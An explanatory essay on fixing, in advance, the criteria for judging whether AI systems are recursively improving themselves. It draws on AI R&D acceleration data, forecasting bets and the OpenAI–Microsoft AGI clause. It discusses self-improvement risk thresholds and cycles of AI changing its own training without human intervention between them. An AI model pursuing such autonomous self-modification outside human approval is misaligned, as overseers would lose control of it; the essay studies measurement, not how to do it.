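# Committing in advance to what would count as AI systems improving themselves

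## How AI takes part in building AI, and why the criteria should be fixed first

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. AI companies already use their own models to write code, run experiments and check results. People disagree about whether this is the start of recursive self-improvement or an ordinary use of tools, and about how much AI would have to do without people before the term applies. In an advance commitment, the parties write down a milestone (an event or level to watch for) and the conditions under which they will accept that it has happened. Doing this before the evidence arrives makes it harder for them to change their criteria to suit it.

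The idea of self-improving machines goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good added that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*).

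Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything. The systems of 2026 do some of the design work far better than people and some of it badly, and Good gave no rule for that case.

### How a model is made, and who does what

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers so that the model better predicts what comes next. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the program strengthens the patterns that led to success. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes so much computing power that a company can afford only a few full-sized runs. Researchers therefore test their ideas on smaller models and use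 only the most successful ideas in the main run.

AI research, which many sources call AI research and development or AI R&D, is all the research and engineering that goes into building AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also counts data collection and better chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's internal work up to August, describes how the work usually proceeds. Researchers devise an improvement, write tests to judge it, write software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and merge what works into the main run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process. OpenAI sorts the work into six phases taken from a scheme by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications,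 building code and datasets, running the training and the tests, analyzing the results, and communicating them.

AI systems first took part in the middle steps of this sequence. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. AI systems also help make the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, an employee of an AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of these environments, far more than one person could have written.

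Running experiments mostly means noticing that something has broken and finding out why. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. At OpenAI, one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. In the analysis phase, models now grade other models' output on a very large scale to filter training data and mark solutions.

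The evidence on design is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Salvaggio, a critic of the industry's claims, points to a study from the summer of 2026 with less favorable results. Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and asked the people who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents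 could set up the software, but they did not drop approaches that had plainly failed.

People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026. This may be changing, though. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes a second OpenAI report, from November. It reports that researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

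### Benchmarks, time horizons and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. For example, SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and accepts a fix if it passes the project's own tests. A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum, after which it can't show which of them is better. This happens quickly. By Anthropic's account, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, they went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. If a five-year bet depends on a benchmark score, the benchmark will probably saturate before the bet is settled.

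METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a measure that leaves more room for scores to rise. Its staff time skilled people on many tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and estimate how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which they predict the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a twelve-hour horizon may take far less than twelve hours to do a twelve-hour task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

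Time horizons saturate as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's collection contained too few very long tasks to narrow the interval.

Any claim about a speed-up also needs a baseline, which can be an earlier period or a different condition. Anthropic used an earlier period when it reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It used a different condition when it polled staff, and the median respondent estimated producing four times as much output as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain. Output per engineer began to climb in 2025, so a later starting point would shrink the first multiple. People who can choose the baseline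 afterwards can therefore make the speed-up look larger or smaller.

### The same fact, claimed by both sides

Suppose a company announces that AI now writes nine-tenths of its code. A worrier and a skeptic both say this is what they predicted. The worrier thinks the models are building their successors, while the skeptic thinks AI is only producing the code and people still decide what to build. The worrier recalls that the skeptic once doubted AI could write usable code at all, and the skeptic recalls that the worrier expected catastrophe once it did. Both become a little more confident in their original views.

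The skeptic and the worrier are both right about the share of code that AI writes, which fits either view. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, those 40 days become 4, the project takes 64 days, and the overall speed-up is about 1.6. Even instant coding would leave 60 days of other work and a speed-up of less than 1.7. Under what engineers call Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the overall speed-up. The skeptic expects the other work to keep taking 60 days, while the worrier expects AI to shorten it next, and AI's share of the code doesn't show which will happen.

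Toner and colleagues found the same pattern among the researchers, forecasters and policy experts at their workshop. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or an early plateau, and both groups held assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence as temporary. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, someone who expected slow progress could see a limit to their general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software that engineers would soon fix. The workshop's organizers concluded that new data might not resolve the disagreement. A criterion is therefore worth fixing only if the two sides expect different results from it, and this should be established before either side knows the result.

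Real disputes closely resemble the invented one. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with a central estimate that research was moving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no clear bottleneck and wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. Eight days later Salvaggio objected that many of the study's measures came from tasks that can be checked automatically. Companies train their models on such tasks, so gains there need not extend to the other abilities that self-improvement would require.

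A skeptic can also agree that the milestone has been reached but deny that it means much. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who thinks a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, considers the growing share of research that AI does and calls the pursuit of full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

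### What a commitment made in advance consists of

A commitment that could have stopped the skeptic and the worrier from both claiming victory has five parts. The first is a criterion precise enough that two opponents who apply it separately get the same answer. The second is a date by which the criterion must be met or the claim fails. The third is a rule about which data count, who supplies them, and what happens if they never become public. These three parts are the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a milestone has been reached. The fourth part is a resolver, the person or body that applies the criteria and announces the answer. The fifth is a consequence, which may be as small as a public admission of error or as large as a halt to training.

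OpenAI's "automated research intern" shows what happens when some of these are missing. In the autumn of 2025, the company set itself the goal of having such a system by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced that it had succeeded. The goal had a date and a definition of the system, which "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. The same announcement disclosed that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to The Rundown AI's summary, in October the agents succeeded at 35% of the tasks of that length that researchers gave them. People who worry about AI progress and people who are skeptical of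 it could disagree about whether this system counts as an intern, and the definition wouldn't settle it. OpenAI also supplied and judged the evidence itself, and its announcement doesn't name anything the company must now do because it reached the goal.

Such commitments are most clearly useful in forecasting. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. Because she had given numbers, she could write by March that these forecasts already felt much too conservative. Yet the interval around the newest measurement, 5.3 to 66 hours, was wider than her range of 15 to 40 hours, so a bet on that measurement alone would have been hard to settle.

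The consequence of meeting the criteria matters most to companies. A threshold is a milestone in a company policy or a law that triggers duties, such as stronger security or a public report. Anthropic has similarly said that any agreement to pause AI development would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Regulators would need the same things in enforceable form. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Opponents in a debate need the least. An agreed paragraph and a trusted third person to judge may be enough, but they have to write the paragraph while both still think they will win.

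### The position in December 2026

No company has announced a system that designs its own successor without people, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are improving fast at work relevant to AI research, and that the improvement is getting harder to measure. Anthropic says the length of task that models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, down from seven. Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can manage in real research are far shorter than extrapolations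 from benchmarks suggest, and more than 30 times shorter if the AI must succeed 80% of the time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that improvement on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judges that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the study's main conclusions. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that it already has.

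## How the criteria moved in earlier disputes about AI

People disagreed about whether machines had reached a milestone long before anyone tried to measure AI's share of AI research. In several of these disputes, they had written down what they expected or would accept, so a reader can check who changed position afterwards. Skeptics, enthusiasts and companies all did.

### Chess and the AI effect

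In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon presented *Programming a computer for playing chess* to a convention of radio engineers. He noted that most people thought skillful chess required thinking. If a machine played well, they would have to either admit that a machine might think or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

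In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The Spokesman-Review carried an article in which Douglas Hofstadter said the win had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't."

Hofstadter had taken Shannon's second choice. In this pattern, called the AI effect, people stop regarding something as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. It appeared again in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a rematch. Time's *How hard is chess* accepted that a person would need significant intelligence to beat the champion, but concluded that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that the true test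 was the ability to create, for example by writing fiction.

Hofstadter at least said openly that he had changed his mind, and he may have been right about chess. Davis, who wrote his review after Kasparov had recovered to win the 1996 match, agreed that events had disproved the prediction. He still thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" about the importance of stepping outside a game and reasoning about it, which is how Kasparov had found Deep Blue's weaknesses. Davis also pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Any person who plays chess well can answer both, so Deep Blue must have chosen its moves in a different way. Davis added that his point would still hold even if a later program beat every human player.

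### The Turing test and the Kapor–Kurzweil rules

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people. Under his proposal, the computer has shown human-level intelligence if the judges can't reliably tell which one it is. Turing set no rules for how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be, so enthusiasts could choose an easy version. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed one such version, and its supporters announced that a computer had passed the Turing test.

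The inventor Ray Kurzweil seemed to have a lot to gain when a chatbot was said to have passed the Turing test in 2014. In 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, to go to charity, that a computer would pass the test by 2029. But he turned the victory down, and in *Kurzweil does not accept victory* (2014) he referred readers to the rules that he and Kapor had "painstakingly devised together". According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript to show why, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

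*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out a test that is much harder to pass than a short chat. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. A computer that all three judges took for a person but ranked as the least human of the four would therefore win the vote and still fail the test.

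Kapor and Kurzweil also settled who would decide. Each fills one seat on a committee of three, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses the third member. Kapor and Kurzweil can change a rule only if both agree, and only because it is inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intention. They defined a human as a person without machine or genetic enhancement by the standards of 2001, so that the basis for comparison would stay the same even as people changed.

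The rules have at least one gap. A test session has three or more trials, each with its own interviews and votes, and the rules don't specify how many trials the computer must pass. The committee can still set that number, but if it waits until it has seen the scores, one side will have a reason to distrust the decision.

### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI will advance, looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano published the result in early 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than a 16% chance, that an AI built before one of the 2022–2025 olympiads could win a gold medal in it under the contest's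 time limits.

Christiano was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem, and gave it a 4% chance of solving it. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing the paper, but thought it better to commit to a procedure in advance. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

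Christiano also wrote down what he would conclude. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would change neither. He measured the credit each man would earn by the ratio of their probabilities. Once he had settled on 16% as Yudkowsky's probability of a gold medal, against his own 8%, that result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, which is one bit of evidence. The absence of a gold medal was only 1.1 times as likely on Christiano's view (92% against 84%), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain much more from winning than Christiano did, but with a forecast of 16% he couldn't say afterwards that he had been nearly certain.

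In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A commenter on *AI achieves silver-medal standard* pointed out that its systems had needed up to three days for some of the problems, far longer than contestants get. Under Christiano's terms, neither man could claim anything from the result.

The deadline also caused disagreement. Early in their exchange, both men had also spoken of the ability existing "by the end of 2025", which could let a model finished in December 2025 win the bet by solving July's problems. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, disagreed about whether such a model would count. Christiano replied on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the contest, which he considered much more precise. Traders also argued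 over whether OpenAI's o3 model could win by solving the 2024 paper, which was older than the model. The market's creator had left such questions to the two bettors, and the market would pay out if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

An open-source requirement could also have reversed the result. Christiano's summary referred to the "time controls etc." of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems that also required entrants to publish their AI as open source before the first day. Yudkowsky had objected to this requirement in advance, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction false even if the ability existed. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, but neither company had released its model. Christiano could have argued that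 "etc." included the open-source requirement, but he confirmed that the answer was yes.

The medals were weaker evidence than they appeared. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had managed. People had made the same objection in 2022, well before the result. In the comments on Christiano's post, a former jury member of a similar contest thought a specialized program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper, the value of five full solutions, without coming close to solving the sixth problem. Christiano had written that with four yearly attempts, AI would probably meet at least one easy paper, so he was more confident that it would fail to solve the hardest problem than that it would miss gold.

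### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition took on commercial importance the next year, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company (OpenAI, 2019), because Microsoft would have commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Its definition follows the Charter almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). That wording doesn't specify how to measure "most economically valuable work".

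In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial condition to their definition of AGI, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarizes. OpenAI's systems also had to be capable of generating returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Profits are easier to measure than general ability, but they can be a poor measure of it. A company might earn $100 billion from narrow products, and competition might keep profits low for a system that outperformed people at most work. The condition also required only the ability to generate the returns, so someone would still have had to judge what a system could earn before it had earned it.

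The next change was to who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, so it would lose less from a declaration than before.

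The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies didn't publish the panel's criteria or name its members. Their chief executives had also played down the milestone that year. In February, Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for the companies to claim they had reached it, and in August Altman had said AGI was "not a super useful term".

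On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether it had been reached, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded from this that the AGI clause was dead, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

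Over seven years, the companies changed the criterion for AGI, then who would decide whether it had been met, and finally what would happen if it had. This was ordinary renegotiation between them, since both agreed to every change and OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI. Outsiders who expected the clause to lead one day to a ruling on whether AGI had been reached had no say in the changes.

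In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI named another milestone. Altman and Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point, The Decoder reported. The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" may be shifting in a similar way, as the title of *RSI Is the New AGI* suggests.

### A forecast that its author could mark as too low

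In her January 2026 forecast, Ajeya Cotra changed her estimate but not the criterion. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. At the long-run pace of slightly under two doublings a year, the longest horizon would reach a little less than 20 hours by December. Recent progress might have been faster, so she raised her median estimate to 24 hours.

Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about twelve hours. Cotra had expected the horizon to grow from five hours to 24 over the year, which is about 2.3 doublings. Going from five to twelve is about 1.3 doublings, so more than half of that growth seemed to have happened already. The twelve-hour estimate was uncertain, but METR's test had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Because her forecast was a number, Cotra could see that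 it was too low, and in her March article she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

In the same article, Cotra questioned the measure itself. Most projects that take months break down into shorter pieces, so a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, and longer horizons would then mean little. She also doubted that METR could make enough hard tasks to test her new figure. She raised these doubts in March, when she published the figure, which could itself turn out to be wrong. Raising them in December, after a bad result, would have looked evasive.

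### Telling a correction from an evasion

Sometimes a system passes a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. Anyone who points this out is correcting the criterion. But someone who doesn't want to admit a mistake can make the same objection. Outsiders can't see the motive, but they can check a few other things.

The date of an objection is the easiest thing to check. Epoch AI's complaint about the olympiad repeated one made three years earlier. In the comments on a separate wager, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a reader objected before the result that winning wouldn't show that AI beats people at mathematics, because proving a major theorem autonomously takes different abilities. Hofstadter's remark about chess came after Deep Blue had won a game, and it contradicted what he had published.

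An objection made in advance is useful only if some possible result would answer it. Davis came close to ruling out every result when he wrote that no future chess victory would affect his main point. His questions about bishops and checkmate were more useful, because a later program could answer them, and today's language models do. The reader who mentioned major theorems also named something that could prove him wrong. A skeptic who thinks that writing code is not really AI research can do the same now by naming the research task that would change their mind.

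Late objections can still be correct, because nobody foresees every way of passing a test. Hofstadter was probably right that chess doesn't need general intelligence, and it would be foolish to ignore an objection like his just because it came late. But the objector should concede that the system met the original criterion, give up whatever they had staked on it, and apply the new criterion only to later results. Christiano conceded in this way, although solving five easy problems was weak evidence of the ability he cared about most.

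For people who announce a success, the question is whether they would have accepted a failure on the same terms. Kurzweil had committed to rules under which he could lose, and in 2014 he kept to them when an easier test would have let him win. Altman and Pachocki have set themselves a deadline for an autonomous researcher, but they plan to define that term when the deadline arrives, so nobody can yet describe a result that they would have to call a failure.

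## What makes a milestone question resolvable

A milestone is easy to criticize if it promises an autonomous researcher that its makers will define in 2028, but even a detailed definition can leave people disagreeing about whether a milestone was met. The people with the most practice at preventing this write questions for forecasting sites such as Manifold and Metaculus, where users publish probabilities for future events. Someone eventually has to announce the answer to each question, which forecasters call resolving it, and the people who were wrong have to accept that answer.

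### The clarity test

Decision analysts check a question's wording with the clarity test, also called the clairvoyant test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including what is in companies' private files, but has no judgment of her own. The question passes if she could answer it without asking what any of the words mean.

"Will AI be improving itself by the end of 2028?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know how much people may help and whether one improvement is enough. "Will AI agents write more than 95% of the code that OpenAI adds in December 2028?" is much better, although she would still have to ask whether code that an agent wrote and a person then edited counts. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists ambiguity first among common failures and gives "AGI" as an example of a term with many meanings.

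A question passes the clarity test if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. It can still be useless, because the people who resolve it can't see every fact. OpenAI knows how much of its code AI agents write, for example, but outsiders depend on what it publishes. The question writer therefore also needs to specify which document will be used to resolve the question and who will resolve it.

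### Sources, deadlines, edge cases and resolvers

The source is the document or dataset in which the answer will appear. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI published measures of how many experiments its researchers run, how many lines of code they change and how its use of agents compares with the cost of human labor. A question about one of these figures would have a precise answer as long as OpenAI keeps publishing it in the same form.

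A milestone question needs two deadlines, one for the event and a later one for evidence that it happened. Companies often describe a model months after building it. If a question has only one deadline, the resolver may answer "no" in January and learn in March that the event had happened in time.

Milestone questions also need rules for edge cases. One Manifold market concerns which of OpenAI's High-risk thresholds an AI system will reach first. Its creator fixed the definitions as OpenAI had published them on December 19, 2023. Unreleased systems count, even if they are still in training, and so does a model that would be High risk without OpenAI's safeguards. If one system crosses several thresholds together, the creator will pick the one it exceeded most impressively. This choice is subjective, but traders know in advance who will make it.

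The same person resolves the question and has promised to decide once they are at least 90% confident. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts", without specifying who they were or how many had to agree. One user wanted to bet but declined because they considered industry experts biased. A Manifold market on the first general AI system can resolve "yes" in three ways: a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee consisting of the question's author and two experts the author chooses. Whichever comes first is enough, so a company's press release could resolve the question without the committee examining it.

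Sources can also disappear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy under which the company tracks dangerous capabilities, used to include a category called Model Autonomy, in which the model o3-mini reached the Medium level. In April 2025 OpenAI published a second version with a new category, AI Self-improvement, and new definitions. Anyone who had bet on when OpenAI would rate a model High for autonomy would have been waiting for a rating the company no longer issued.

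A company may revise the definitions a question relies on, and the question's writer can prepare for this in two ways. Fixing the old definitions, as the creator of the Manifold market did, keeps the meaning stable, but the resolver then has to judge without an official rating. Following the company's newest version keeps the official rating but lets the company change the criterion. The writer should also decide what happens if the company publishes nothing. If the question then resolves "no", a company can produce that answer by withholding the evidence. If the question is voided, everyone gets their stake back and nobody learns whose forecast was better.

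### Easy to check, or worth knowing

The easiest questions to resolve use numbers that somebody already publishes on a schedule. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically. According to the paper, earlier systems of this kind relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices, which limited how varied and useful the questions could be. Questions about self-improvement involve the same trade-off. Many people care whether AI research still needs human judgment, but no published number shows that, and few people care about questions that anyone can check, such as whether a model scores above 90% on a public benchmark.

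People can agree that a convenient criterion, such as a company's announcement, has been met and still disagree about what is happening inside the company. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be doing most AI research by 2029, and uses a company's announcement as her criterion. She thinks the company is 90% likely to announce this if it is true, and 20% likely if it is false, because the company's definition is loose. Her forecast for the announcement should be 41% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2). If the announcement comes, she should raise her probability that AI does most of the research to about 66% (0.27 ÷ 0.41). A skeptic who also starts from 30%, but thinks the company is 60% likely to make the announcement if it is false, should go only to 39%.

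Seven traders have bet on this gap in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, putting the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%. The market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the AI that satisfies Metaculus's criteria "AGI". The creator was asking about what people care about, but had to use a personal feeling as the criterion.

### When OpenAI will report reaching its own levels

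Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the following risk levels on AI Self-improvement?* opened on July 1, 2025, and is open to forecasts until 2041. It covers two levels, High, at which a model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a good engineering assistant would, and Critical, at which AI research is fully automated. In an early snapshot, the combined forecast of 42 people was April 2029 for High and October 2032 for Critical. By autumn 2025, 45 people had forecast, and the dates had moved up to December 2028 and September 2031.

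OpenAI reported a model at High 25 months before the date that forecasters had given a year earlier. On November 17, 2026, the company published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold. The other model, GPT-6.2 Sol, fell below it, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed all three models of an earlier family below High. The November report meets the condition for High, but the question about Critical remains open.

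The criterion is easy to check because it is an announcement. But forecasters had to predict both when a model would have the ability and when OpenAI would acknowledge it, and a two-year error could come from either. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting the result instead of dodging it. If OpenAI had dodged it, the answer would still have been "not yet", even though the same model was in use. OpenAI also described Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. Under the question's terms, such a model counts only from the day OpenAI reports it.

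Questions are harder to resolve when a rating is precautionary. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it decided to "treat" one version as High for biological and chemical risk but said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. A literal reader could say that OpenAI hadn't reported reaching the level. In October 2025, Metaculus's companion question on those risks still showed a forecast of April 2026 for High. That suggests the site hadn't counted the precautionary rating, although only one person had made a forecast and perhaps nobody had checked. With Astra, OpenAI avoided the problem by stating that the model meets the threshold.

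Copying a clear question can introduce a new ambiguity. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* reproduces the Metaculus definitions and adds "As reported by OpenAI", but its traders bet on dates with labels such as "Before H2 2026", and the clairvoyant would have to ask what that label means. Read literally, it means before July 1, 2026, so a report in November 2026 would first count under "Before H1 2027", to which traders had given 31%. If it means by the end of that half-year, the report would count under "Before H2 2026", to which they had given 20%.

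### Three improvement cycles of 5%

Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* comes closer to what people mean by recursive self-improvement. A single AI system must identify and make changes to its own training, architecture or inference pipeline (the software that runs a trained model and produces its answers). Each cycle must raise its score on a standardized benchmark by at least 5%. The system must complete three cycles in a row, with no human intervention in between and without choosing from a menu of improvements that people designed. An independent party must verify the result.

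The question came from Future Shock, a website that predicted July 2027, give or take six months. Manifold's traders gave only a 26% chance that it would happen before October 2027. But there were only two traders, and they put the chance at 50% both before December 2029 and before December 2030, which implies no chance of it happening between those dates.

A trivial loop could satisfy these terms. For example, a small model might start by solving 20 of the 200 problems in a benchmark. In the first cycle, it decides to attempt every problem five times and submit its most common answer. In the second, it allows itself more time to reason, and in the third, it starts using a calculator. These are all changes to its inference pipeline, and it chose them without being given a list of options. If it solves 21 problems after the first cycle, 23 after the second and 25 after the third, each score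 is at least 5% higher than the last. Yet it solves only five more problems than it did at the start and is no better at finding a fourth improvement. Luck could account for much of the gain, since a model that solves about 20 of 200 problems will often score four higher or lower on a retest.

The 5% could also be read more strictly as five percentage points, which would require the model to solve 30, 40 and 50 problems. On either reading, a system that starts above about 86% cannot qualify, because it would reach 100% before completing the third gain. The strongest models could therefore fail on a benchmark because their starting scores are too high, and the question doesn't name a benchmark.

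A company's agents might do nearly all the work on three successive models, each finished in half the time of the one before, while a person reads the results after each model and approves the next training run. This loop would matter far more than the calculator, but it would fail the criterion because a person intervened between cycles. OpenAI works in roughly this way, with people deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. As long as they do, it can't meet the criterion, however fast its research becomes. Requiring human approval for safety reasons would therefore keep a company from ever triggering a milestone that a careless company might reach.

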